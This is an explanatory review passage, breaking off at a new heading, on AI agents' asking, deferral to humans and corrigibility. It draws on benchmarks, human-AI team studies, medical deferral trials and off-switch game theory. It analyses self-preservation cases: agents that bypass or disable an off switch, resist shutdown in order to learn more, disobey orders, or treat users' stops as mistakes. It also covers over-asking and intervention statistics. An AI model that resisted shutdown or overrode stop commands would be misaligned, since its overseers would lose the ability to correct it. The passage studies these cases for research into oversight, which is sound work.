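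Neither comparison measures timidity. A good question can make an interruption unnecessary, so an agent that asks at the right moments might well ask more often than users interrupt. The reasons for stopping are more informative. In Anthropic's data, 35% of the agent's stops offered the user a choice between approaches, 21% sought diagnostic information or test results, 13% clarified a vague request, 12% asked for missing credentials or access, and 11% sought approval before an action. Often only the user can supply missing credentials, but a choice between approaches may depend on the user's preference or may be one the agent could have made itself.

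Anthropic acknowledges that some of Claude's questions may be unnecessary or badly timed, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect the count. It trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, but doesn't say whether that training uses records of users' interruptions.

### Needless questions and missed ones

Researchers can count needless questions only if they know which questions were needed. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) therefore removed or muddled three to five pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. For example, a task might call for "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could question a simulated human, which answered only if a question targeted one of these gaps.

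| Model | Needless questions | Gaps it asked about | Tasks solved within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 47% | 53% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64% | 50% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61% | 48% | 20% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 38% | 29% | 15% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 44% | 18% | 4% |

Most of these models asked many needless questions and also missed at least half of the gaps, so they were both too timid and too bold. Adjusting the threshold for asking can't fix both problems, because lowering it would produce more needless questions and raising it would leave more gaps. The share of needless questions may be somewhat overstated, because a real colleague might have found some of the rejected questions useful, and in a validation test the simulated human failed to recognise about 9% of relevant questions.

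Trinh and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask questions. The model gained 0.3 for each relevant question, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and at the end gained the share of gaps it had found. Ignoring that final reward, a question is worth asking if it has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. In a task with four gaps, finding a new one adds another 0.25, which lowers the threshold to about 15%. The model could therefore ask many needless questions and still increase its reward. Even so, the share of needless questions fell on new tasks, and the model found more gaps and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa. A model can evidently learn to ask better questions, but the labels used here came from gaps the researchers had planted, and an intervention record has no list of gaps.

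Other researchers have trained models to abstain when a question can't be answered. According to Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, the method in *TIAR* (2026) rewards abstaining if the attempt would have failed and penalises it if the attempt would have succeeded, which discourages needless caution. Needless abstention still varied with the kind of question. For several of the models tested, about 1% of abstentions were needless on maths problems with missing information, compared with about a quarter on questions with a false premise.

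Simply telling an agent to ask more seems to achieve little. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hid 40% of the sentences in simulated customers' replies from agents making bookings. A prompt warning that replies might be incomplete made the agents ask five times as often after a hidden sentence, but their success rate changed by less than two percentage points. The agents didn't know what was missing, and also marked about half of the details they had received as missing. Likewise, when *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) forced agents to ask one question per session, they asked more but chose their questions no better.

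Limiting agents' questions reduces their performance only modestly. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang (2026) tested eight models on customer-service tasks and measured the demand on users' attention, counting pointless or confusing questions more heavily. A limit of one to three questions cut that demand by 36–73%, while the agents kept 86–94% of the reward they earned without a limit. Many of the extra questions therefore improved performance little, though a company whose errors are expensive might want to keep them.

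Models can also step in too readily when the roles are reversed and they decide whether to intervene. Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistants Overassist*, had models and people watch a simulated student reason through brain teasers. The models intervened in 94% of episodes and the people in 74%. On a wider set of problems, models intervened in 90% of episodes when they watched the attempt unfold, but in 54% when they saw the whole attempt and its result. With that information, they almost never intervened when the student would have succeeded alone. Much of the excess thus came from not knowing whether the student would recover. These models had not been trained on intervention records for the task, so the study shows a tendency they had without such training.

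In *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) measured excess asking more directly. They first let three models decide when to seek support in four kinds of task, and recorded how often each model went without support that would have improved its answer. They then added a separate system that learns how likely support is to help and asks when that estimate is high enough. It also asks at random in a small share of other cases, because the benefit of support can be observed only when someone provides it.

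At the same rate of missed support, the best versions of this system asked for support less often than the models did in all 12 combinations of model and task. The models' extra requests therefore did not reduce missed support. The support came from sources such as databases, medical test results and a stronger model, rather than from people, who can get tired and start approving requests without reading them.

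## How human-AI teams perform when a model assigns the decisions

The fourth premise is that a learned rule still works once the model acts on it and people adapt. The learning-to-defer rule depends on this premise because it treats the human's accuracy on each case as fixed. But a person, unlike a database, may answer differently depending on the rule that decides when to consult them.

### Complementarity

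A team shows complementarity when it does better than both the human alone and the AI alone. Doing better than only the human is a weaker result. If a person is right 70% of the time, the AI 85% and the two together 80%, the AI has helped the person, but using the AI alone would lead to fewer errors.

In theory, deferral should produce complementarity whenever the human and the model are good at different things. Take two equally common types of case, A and B:

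| | Type A | Type B | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Model alone | 70% | 85% | 77.5% |
| Model keeps B and defers A | 90% | 85% | 87.5% |

A perfect rule can't do worse than the better of the human and the model, since it could send every case to that one. But the last row assumes that the human stays 90% accurate on type A cases after the model starts sending only those. If the human's accuracy on them fell to 80%, the team would lose half of its gain over the model alone, and at 70% it would lose all of it.

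### What the average experiment found

Two meta-analyses pool the results of experiments on human-AI teams. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covered 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered generative AI, which writes text or makes images, using 420 papers found by October 26, 2026. For the later analysis, AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data.

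Both report a measure called Hedges' g, which puts results on a common scale:

g ≈ (team's average score − comparison's average score) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary. The full formula includes a small correction for experiments with few participants. If unaided people average 70 points with a standard deviation of 10, a g of 0.53 means the team averages 75.3.

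| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the human alone | 0.64 | 0.53 (1,955 results) |
| Team against the better of human and AI | −0.23 | −0.35 (171 results) |

On average, AI helped people, but the teams did not achieve complementarity. The change from −0.23 to −0.35 doesn't show that teams have become worse, because the margins of error overlap and the two analyses covered almost entirely different experiments. The 2026 figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers did not test the AI alone, and it is −0.20 without the outliers.

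The results behind these averages vary widely, and sampling error explains only about 6–7% of that variation in the 2026 analysis. The rest reflects real differences between the experiments. One important difference is whether the human or the AI performed better alone. In the 2024 analysis, teams beat the human alone by 0.46 when the human was stronger, and fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was stronger.

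Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, compared with 73% for the AI and 69% for the team. When the task was identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73% and the team 90%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

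That explanation fits how most of the experiments worked. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a human saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. The person therefore chose when to rely on the AI, whereas in learned deferral the model chooses when to rely on the person. Only three of the experiments divided the work between human and AI in advance. In those three, the average effect compared with the better of the human or AI alone was g = 0.22, but the margin of error ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a loss or a large gain.

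In the 2026 analysis, teams that divided the work did better than teams that didn't. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test because they didn't correct for the many comparisons they made, and because teams that divided the work may have differed in other ways. So neither analysis can settle whether a learned deferral rule works in practice.

### Deferral in medical imaging

Medical imaging offers more direct evidence. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) introduces CoDoC, which adds a deferral rule to an existing diagnostic AI without changing the AI. Each training case must include the AI's confidence score, a clinician's reading and the true diagnosis, for example from a biopsy. CoDoC uses these cases to estimate whether the AI or the clinician is more reliable at each confidence level. Typically, it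 accepts the AI's answer when the score is very high or very low and defers to the clinician when it is in between.

The researchers tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 British women. In normal practice, two readers examine each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. In a simulation where CoDoC deferred uncertain cases to that process, the programme found as many cancers but recalled 41 women per 1,000 for further tests instead of 48. It needed 0.7 human readings per woman instead of 2.1.

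In tuberculosis screening with five commercial AI systems, CoDoC reduced false alarms for three but brought no improvement for the two most accurate. To test whether a better rule could have helped those two, the researchers let the rule defer in up to ten separate ranges of confidence and trained it on the test data itself, so it had already seen the correct answers. Even then it barely improved on the AI alone, which means the two systems' confidence scores were of almost no use for identifying cases where clinicians would do better than the AI.

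All of these results come from past records, in which clinicians had read the images without an AI choosing cases for them. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, call the work purely theoretical and note that none of it took place in real clinics. CoDoC's results show what a team could achieve if clinicians read deferred images as they had before.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a Swedish trial of a related scheme, in which about 106,000 women were randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. The software scored each mammogram for risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, with no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between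 screenings were 12% less common with AI, though this difference could be due to chance. Interim results had shown a 44% reduction in reading work, according to ecancer (2026).

The trial is good evidence that a model can direct human attention well when the humans know it is doing so. It is weaker evidence about deferral, because at least one radiologist read every image and the score decided only how many radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the trial can't separate the effect of routing from that of the marks. It also can't test complementarity, because it had no group screened by AI alone.

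### Telling people that the AI has deferred

Simulations like CoDoC's assume that a clinician who receives a deferred case decides as if no AI were involved. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians, who chose treatments for hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these or none. An AI gave a separate score for each condition.

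Every clinician first treated three patients without AI. For the next six, one group saw all of the AI's predictions. For the other group, the software hid the wrong predictions, along with a few correct ones, and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. The table compares decisions about the conditions for which the software hid its prediction, or would have hidden it:

| | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
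|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Predictions shown, mostly wrong | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferring prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians missed as many needed ones as when the AI misled them. They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, although they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. Or they may have been distracted by the predictions still on the screen for the other two conditions. A coding agent that carries out most of a plan and asks about one step similarly gives its user incomplete information.

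The extra missed treatments came mainly from clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice. Their rate rose by 13 percentage points, compared with 2 points for those with experience, so the problem might fade with use. But Jabbour and colleagues did not design the study to compare these groups, which also differed in age and profession. The cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the difference between cases with and without AI. The software also used the known diagnoses to decide what to hide, which no real system could do.

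In another experiment, telling people that a model had deferred helped. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people whether photographs from wildlife cameras contained an animal. Participants did not know that the model had deferred every photograph. Each photograph came with one of four messages, saying that the model had deferred, what it predicted, both or neither.

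People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told only that the AI had deferred. The researchers think the message made people concentrate harder by suggesting that the photograph was difficult. Showing the AI's prediction lowered accuracy. When a wrong prediction was shown alone, people were right only 41.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

Bondi and colleagues doubt that these effects will hold for other tasks, but their data show why a person's overall accuracy is a poor guide to their accuracy on deferred cases. Individual volunteers in the original project had labelled about 96% of photographs correctly, while the participants managed about 60% on the deferred ones. The participants were not the original volunteers, and the researchers had chosen photographs on which the model was right only half the time, but the gap is still very large.

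In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) found that their 196 participants performed better and were more satisfied when an AI delegated cases to them than when they did the task alone, whether or not they knew about the delegation. The researchers attribute these improvements to participants' greater confidence in their own ability. The AI may also have delegated cases that suited people better, so the gain doesn't necessarily mean that anyone did better on the same case.

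The effect of announcing a deferral can therefore go in either direction, so a developer can't look up the right correction. The developer has to estimate the value of a in the deferral rule from people who receive the cases and messages the system will actually send.

### When the deferred cases are mostly alike

A deferral rule also changes the mix of cases that a person sees. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) studied this in two steps, first measuring which cases three deferral methods pass to a person. One method defers when the classifier's confidence is low, another compares that confidence with a prediction of human error, and the third uses the surrogate loss by Mozannar and colleagues that guarantees realizable consistency.

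On a set of chest X-rays, only 3.2% of the training images belonged to the rare class, which was a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred 10% of all images, they deferred between 38% and 48% of the rare ones. In three other datasets, the researchers removed training examples of one class and measured how much of the deferred set that class then made up:

| Data | Low confidence | Comparison with human error | Realizable surrogate |
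|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy images | 53.2% → 91.2% | 45.9% → 67.4% | 51.3% → 89.7% |
| Hate speech | 47.4% → 91.9% | 50.2% → 89.8% | 47.2% → 92.5% |
| Photographs in ten classes | 6.8% → 27.3% | 6.5% → 33.0% | 5.6% → 29.9% |

This is what a good rule should do if a model is bad at classes it has rarely seen. The question is how people cope with the result. Pesenti and colleagues recruited 300 people online and kept the 226 who had not repeatedly left the browser tab. Each person classified 150 deferred galaxy images as smooth or not smooth, without learning whether the answers were right. One group saw equal numbers of each class, and for the other two groups 90% of the images belonged to one class. The two approximate figures below follow from the other averages:

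| Mix of images | Smooth images classified correctly | Non-smooth images classified correctly | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| Half and half | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 90% non-smooth | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

People did worse on whichever class was common. Because most of their images belonged to that class, they got about ten percentage points fewer right overall. The statistical test still found no overall difference between the three groups (p = 0.735), because it gave both classes equal weight. Averaged that way, the groups scored about 74%, 75% and 72%.

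The skewed mix therefore seems to have led people to give answers in the wrong proportions, without making them worse at telling galaxies apart. In the group where 90% of the images were smooth, the averages imply that people answered "smooth" only about 57% of the time, as if they expected roughly equal numbers. The researchers suggest a similar explanation, which they call the test-taker's effect, where a student who has answered "A" many times in a row starts to doubt the next "A". In the skewed groups, people who changed their answer after a long run of identical ones were more often wrong, but the researchers did this analysis only after seeing the main result.

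Research on visual search has found the opposite error, in which airport screeners and radiologists tend to miss rare targets (the prevalence effect). The galaxy participants had no experience of the true mix and got no feedback, while a screener who has seen thousands of harmless bags expects the next one to be harmless. A person reviewing an agent's commands is probably more like the screener, and so more likely to miss a rare dangerous command than to refuse harmless ones.

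The researchers chose the 90–10 split from the visual search literature, and a real system could produce a different one. If collapsed lungs also appeared in 3.2% of the chest X-rays in use, the deferral rates above would make those X-rays only 12–16% of the deferred images, which is still a more even mix than the reader would get by reading everything. Deferral makes the mix more lopsided when a class is rare in training but common in use, which can happen when a developer trains a model in one place and uses it in another.

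### How the effects feed back into training

The experiments with clinicians, wildlife photographs and galaxies each measured people's decisions once. If those decisions also become training data, the effects of the model's rule for assigning cases can build up. The rule determines which cases people see and how those cases are presented, which affects how well people decide. Their decisions then shape the next version of the rule.

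Suppose an agent is right about changes to a settings file 80% of the time, its user is right 90% of the time, and asking carries a penalty of 0.05. The value of intervention is 0.90 − 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.05, so the agent should ask. After the agent asks dozens of similar questions, the user pays less attention because of them and is right only 82% of the time. The value of intervention falls to −0.03, so the rule the agent learned in training, which was correct then, is now wrong.

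The retrained model's behavior depends on how the developer labels the new records. If someone checks how the changes turned out, the model will learn that the user is right 82% of the time and stop requesting the user's input. The user's accuracy may then recover, and a later version may start requesting input again, so the rule could keep switching back and forth.

If the developer instead treats the user's decisions as the right answers, the user's measured accuracy is 100% by definition, which hides the decline. A model that applied the deferral rule to these labels would keep asking until it agreed with the user 95% of the time, since 1 − 0.95 − 0.05 = 0. By then, it would have learned to repeat the user's predictable mistakes.

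*Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2022) analyses a system in which the people who receive deferred cases also supply the training labels. In its example, each expert is always right about one group of people and right half the time about the other. If 80% of the experts are biased against the same group, a system that picks experts at random starts with 90% accuracy for the favoured group and 60% for the other.

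Training then rewards experts who agree with the system's combined answer and penalises those who don't. Most experts share the bias, so the few who judge the disadvantaged group well get no lasting advantage. Keswani and colleagues proved that the gap in accuracy does not shrink no matter how many times the system retrains on its own answers.

The proposed remedy is to start with outside information about which experts suit which cases, such as the experts' backgrounds, so that the early labels are more accurate. This improved results in tests, but it requires information about the experts that the log doesn't contain. The analysis also treats each expert's accuracy as fixed, while the experiments on how people respond to deferral did not retrain a model. None of these studies measured the combined effect with real people over several rounds.

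### Retraining, planted cases and random audits

Developers can retrain a deferral rule as conditions change, and CoDoC provides some evidence that this works when true outcomes are available. Its mammography AI was less accurate for women at an American screening centre that had supplied none of its training data. After the researchers retrained only the deferral rule on local cases with known diagnoses, the simulated team detected 6.9 percentage points more cancers than the centre's own readers, with no meaningful increase in false alarms. Retraining on as few as 40 local cases also helped somewhat.

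That test concerned a change in patients. To correct for a change in reviewers, the developer would need decisions made while the rule was in use and a record of what each reviewer saw, including the message and the recent run of cases. Retraining on old readings would reproduce the old estimate of human accuracy.

Planted cases with known answers can measure that accuracy directly, and Anthropic's experiment with swapped commands showed that they can reveal falling attention during a session. But collecting enough of them is slow. If a reviewer is right about 80% of the time, it takes 200 planted cases to estimate that rate to within about 6 percentage points. If one in 50 escalations is planted, that requires 10,000 escalations. Planting many more would speed this up, but it would also change the mix of cases and perhaps the behaviour the developer wants to measure.

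In a random audit, the system sends people a random sample of the cases it would otherwise handle alone. Audits show how people and the model compare on those cases. Kiyani and colleagues' system does something similar when it occasionally requests support at random.

Audits could also make the mix of cases the reviewer sees less lopsided. Suppose an agent defers 100 of 1,000 cases, 90 of them from one class, and handles the other 900 itself. Auditing 5% of those 900 adds 45 cases. If 5% of the added cases belong to the same class, its share of what the reviewer sees falls from 90% to about 64%. However, the reviewer has 45% more cases to check, which could itself reduce attention.

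An audit depends on a reliable standard of correctness. If the same tired reviewer judges the audited cases and nobody checks the result, the audit adds more of the labels that caused the problem. Later outcomes, where they exist, are a better standard, and a developer could use them to compare the working team with the model alone and with people who work without it. None of the deferral experiments described here followed a team through repeated retraining, with or without planted cases and audits, so whether these measures would keep a rule accurate remains untested.

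## Deferring to competence and accepting correction

Even if reviewers were attentive and audits kept a learned rule accurate, the rule might not carry over to cases where the model estimates that it knows better than the human. Corrigibility depends on the rule carrying over, because an agent that accepts correction only when it agrees offers little protection against its own mistakes.

An agent can let a human decide because the human is more likely to be right (competence-based deference) or because the human is entitled to make the decision (authority-based deference). A junior doctor who asks a specialist to read a scan is deferring to competence. If the patient then refuses treatment, the doctor accepts this because the decision belongs to the patient, even if the doctor is sure the refusal is a mistake.

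In the branch example, suppose the user presses stop while the agent is sure that nobody needs the branches. An agent that defers only to competence would continue if it could, whereas one that defers to authority would halt. Intervention records rarely distinguish the two, because the software normally halts the agent when the user presses stop. The log then contains no cases in which the agent could have continued but chose not to.

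### Why a better model defers less

The learning-to-defer rule leads to an argument against relying on it for corrigibility:

1. The model defers only when the human's accuracy exceeds its own by more than the penalty for asking.
2. As models improve, they become more accurate than their reviewers on more kinds of case.
3. A well-calibrated model recognises this and stops deferring on those cases.
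4. A model that was more accurate on every kind of case would never defer.
5. A corrigible model would still accept correction.

A defender of learned deference could deny that models will overtake their reviewers in every area. There is evidence that they already have in some, since Anthropic's automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than its testers did, and a risk score outperformed nine in ten bail judges. But people often know things that a model doesn't. The child-welfare hotline workers had spoken to the callers, and a user may be the only one who knows that a colleague needs a branch. Users also know a good deal about what they want. These advantages give a model reasons to keep asking, but they may shrink as models get access to more information, and they don't help when a model wrongly believes it has all the relevant facts.

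Another reply is that real models are badly calibrated, which is true but makes the problem worse. Suppose an agent thinks it is right about some type of deletion 99% of the time, but it is really right 60% of the time, and its reviewer is right 90% of the time. The rule tells the agent to carry on, because its estimate of its own accuracy is higher than the reviewer's accuracy. A stop command is most valuable in a case like this, because it can correct an error in the estimate the rule depends on.

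The most promising reply is that the rule should be used only to decide when the agent asks. An agent that asks less as it improves is not a problem if it still stops when told to. Stop commands then need a separate rule. The simplest is to count disobedience as a harm, such as one equal to losing 100 minutes of work. But an agent that expected to save 200 minutes by continuing would still ignore the command. Any fixed penalty has this weakness unless the possible gains are also limited.

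This affects how developers should label intervention records. To teach a model when asking is worthwhile, they need labels that show which interventions helped. If they used the same labels to teach it how to respond to stops, the model would learn that some stops were mistakes and that carrying on would have been better. For authority-based deference, the right response to an authorised stop is to halt, even in records where the stop did harm.

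### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) tries to derive obedience from an agent's uncertainty about its own goal. In its model, a robot can act without human oversight, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

The action is worth U to the human, and switching off is worth 0. The robot's goal is to maximise U, but it doesn't know U's value. The human does. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) kept the assumption that the human knows U.

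Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4:

- Acting directly is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Waiting for a perfect reviewer is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the reviewer allows the good action and blocks the bad one.

The robot therefore gains 4 by leaving the switch alone. In general, its incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

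where π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U. With a perfect reviewer, Δ is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. If the human instead allowed half of all actions at random, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better by acting. The incentive to wait comes entirely from the information in the human's decision.

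Now suppose the reviewer stops 14% of bad actions and approves 97% of good ones. The first figure resembles the refusal rate of Anthropic's testers, and the second resembles the approval rate of ordinary users, a different group. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 0.97 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.86 × 10, or about 2.4. The robot still gains by waiting, but only about 0.4, so asking would not be worthwhile if it reduced the payoff by 0.5.

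The result also depends on how confident the robot is:

| Probability that the action is good | Act directly | Wait for the perfect reviewer | Wait for the inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −2.0 | 4.0 | −1.3 |
| 60% | 2.0 | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 90% | 8.0 | 9.0 | 7.9 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.5 |

With the inattentive reviewer, the robot waits only if it puts the probability between about 47% and 82%. It switches itself off below that range and bypasses the human above it. With the perfect reviewer, the robot always gains by waiting, but at 99% the gain is only 0.1, so even a small penalty for asking would cancel it.

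Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot certain of the human's utility U has no reason to bypass a perfectly rational human but does have a reason to bypass anyone else. They don't think this is always bad, since a car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. They also warn against making a robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies, because that makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

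*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the model to a robot that has to learn the human's preferences from signals. If the human is only partly rational, the robot will not leave the switch alone unless it is uncertain. Uncertainty is not sufficient, however, as the 90% row of the table shows.

In the off-switch game, deference therefore depends on the human's competence. The robot lets the human switch it off because the human's decision is good evidence about what is best, and it stops doing so when that evidence becomes too weak to matter.

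### Obedience to people who make mistakes

In the off-switch game, the robot's uncertainty is taken as given. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that learns what a person wants from the person's orders. At each step the person orders an action, and the robot decides whether to obey. The person is more likely to give better orders but sometimes gives bad ones.

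"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise, it can do better by working out what the person wants and sometimes disobeying. In the paper's simulations, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best. The more mistakes a person made, the more the robot eventually gained from disobeying, though it also learned more slowly because the orders were less informative.

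These results assume that the robot's model of the person includes everything the person cares about. When Milli and colleagues removed some of these things from the model, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than a robot that obeyed blindly. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient and did no lasting harm.

Intervention records are likely to cause the more dangerous of these errors. If a user refuses to let a branch be deleted because a colleague needs it, but the log doesn't mention the colleague, a model trained on the log may treat the refusal as a mistake. With enough such cases, it would learn that this user's refusals are unreliable.

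The paper suggests that a robot obey for a trial period while checking whether its model can explain each order on its own. A robot that fits its estimate to a single order should nearly always be able to explain that order, so if it often can't, its model is probably missing something and it should go on obeying. In simulation, a trial of ten orders improved the performance of robots whose models were missing features. The researchers conclude that robots should err towards obedience for now and eventually decide for themselves when to obey. Their case for obedience rests on the flaws in present models, so it weakens as models improve.

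### Fully updated deference

The best-known objection to basing corrigibility on uncertainty is that an agent can lose its reason to defer as it learns. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that an agent unsure of its true goal can observe humans until it has "fully updated", meaning it has learned all it can about the goal, and then pursue the goal itself instead of letting them decide.

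Suppose the robot in the off-switch game could find out for itself whether the action is good, but doing so reduced its payoff by 1. Learning first would be worth 6 − 1 = 5, which is less than waiting for the perfect reviewer (6) but much more than waiting for the inattentive one (2.4). If the robot had to stay switched on to learn, it would have a reason to disable the switch. An agent that expects to learn more later therefore has a reason to resist shutdown now. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that the human's use of the switch is the only source of information about the goal in their model.

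The article considers several ways to save the proposal:

- The designers could make the agent believe that it can't learn the goal by watching people. But the agent defers because it expects people's behaviour to reflect the goal, and if it does, watching them is informative.
- People's behaviour could be ambiguous between several possible goals, yet good enough by the standards of all of them. But a more capable agent could probably find actions that were even better by all of those standards.
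- The agent's uncertainty could be impossible to resolve. It would then average over the possibilities and pursue the average as a fixed goal.

Supporters of uncertainty-based designs can reply that an agent that has correctly learned what people want no longer needs to defer. The article accepts this, but points out that anyone who could guarantee such learning would already have solved most of the alignment problem. The disagreement is about whether the agent would learn the right goal. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the worry with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It would have a reason to ask people about the colour, but their answers would not make it give up on paperclips.

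A model trained to predict approvals has a more ordinary version of this problem. Once it can predict exactly what a reviewer will click, asking the reviewer gives it no new information.

### Whether corrigibility corrects itself

In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) defends a kind of obedience that doesn't depend on uncertainty. He describes an agent that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, including a preference for being able to switch it off. When the overseer presses the off button, the agent turns off because the overseer wants it to, not because the press is evidence about some deeper goal. The agent would still have this reason to turn off if it learned more about the overseer.

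Christiano argues that this is also easy to get roughly right. A model doesn't need a detailed understanding of human values to predict that people want a machine to stop when they press stop, or that they don't want it to lie to them. He expects more capable models to predict this better.

He claims more broadly that corrigibility is a "basin of attraction". An agent with a slightly wrong idea of its overseer's preferences can still tell that the overseer would want the error fixed, so it will help fix the error and try to build more corrigible successors. Developers would only have to get close enough for this process to begin. By contrast, if an agent accepts correction only because it shares the overseer's long-term values, a small difference in those values could make them adversaries.

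Critics have questioned how much the metaphor explains. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* describes the idea as an abstract way of talking about ordinary engineering, in which people test a system, work out what is wrong and design a fix. A corrigible agent won't obstruct that work, but the engineers still have to notice and understand a flaw, and one that nobody detects could persist.

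*A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) adds that an agent can be corrigible and still lead its overseer astray. Many powerful people prefer advisers who confirm what they already believe, and an agent that satisfied this preference would make the overseer worse at correcting the agent. The post argues that safety therefore also requires a broad basin of attraction around the overseer's true values.

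A third objection, which Christiano attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that an AI could seem corrigible while it is less capable than humans, then behave in extreme ways when it becomes more intelligent and reconsiders the principle it was following. Christiano replies that he expects corrigibility to shape how the agent reasons rather than to be a principle it considers explicitly. But he grants that learned corrigibility can fail in unfamiliar situations, and he proposes training on deliberately difficult cases to reduce that risk.

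Intervention records contain some of what his approach needs, since an approval roughly indicates how happy the user would be with an action. But a model that learns only about individual actions could miss users' most important preference, which is for their stop commands to work.

### Ranking obedience above the task

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues set out five requirements for a corrigible agent in a 2015 paper, also called *Corrigibility*. Nayebi (2025) restates them in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. The agent must shut down when asked, must not prevent people from asking, must not cause its own shutdown, must ensure that any agents it creates are corrigible too, and must otherwise pursue its normal goal.

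Soares and colleagues tried to adjust an agent's goal so that it would meet such requirements. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result was an agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Such an agent has no reason to resist shutdown, but also no reason to keep the switch working.

Nayebi's solution gives the agent five separate objectives, ranked in this order: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Their weights are far enough apart that no gain on the lower objectives can make up for a failure to wait for approval.

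For example, suppose the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the task score lies between −1 and +1. Waiting scores +1 on the top objective and acting without approval scores −1, so acting loses 14 points. The agent could gain at most 13 points by acting, with 8 from truthfulness, 3 from avoiding irreversible effects and 2 from the task. It therefore waits, however sure it is that the human is wrong. This weighting avoids the weakness of a fixed penalty for disobedience, but only because the task score has a limit.

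The guarantee also covers agents that have learned their objectives imperfectly, but the limit on the probability of a violation rises in proportion to the errors in the agent's learning and planning. Nayebi also proves that no procedure can determine, for every possible agent, whether it will ever break these rules after someone has tampered with it, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

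The main drawback is that the agent asks for approval whenever it can. Judged by the value of intervention, that is extremely timid, and constant prompts seem to make reviewers stop reading. Nayebi proves that the design benefits people if the reviewer is vigilant and switches the agent off whenever its action would do more harm than good. Anthropic's testers were far less vigilant than that. In the off-switch example, an agent that always waited for the inattentive reviewer would lose 1.3 on average if only 40% of its actions were good. Nayebi also shows that corrigibility alone doesn't guarantee a good outcome.

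Nayebi suggests learning the task objective from ordinary human feedback, and intervention records could supply some of that feedback. If the model picked up reviewers' bad habits, the damage would be confined to the task objective, which ranks lowest. The records could not safely teach the highest-ranked objective, because they include many actions that users had told the software to run without asking.

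### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

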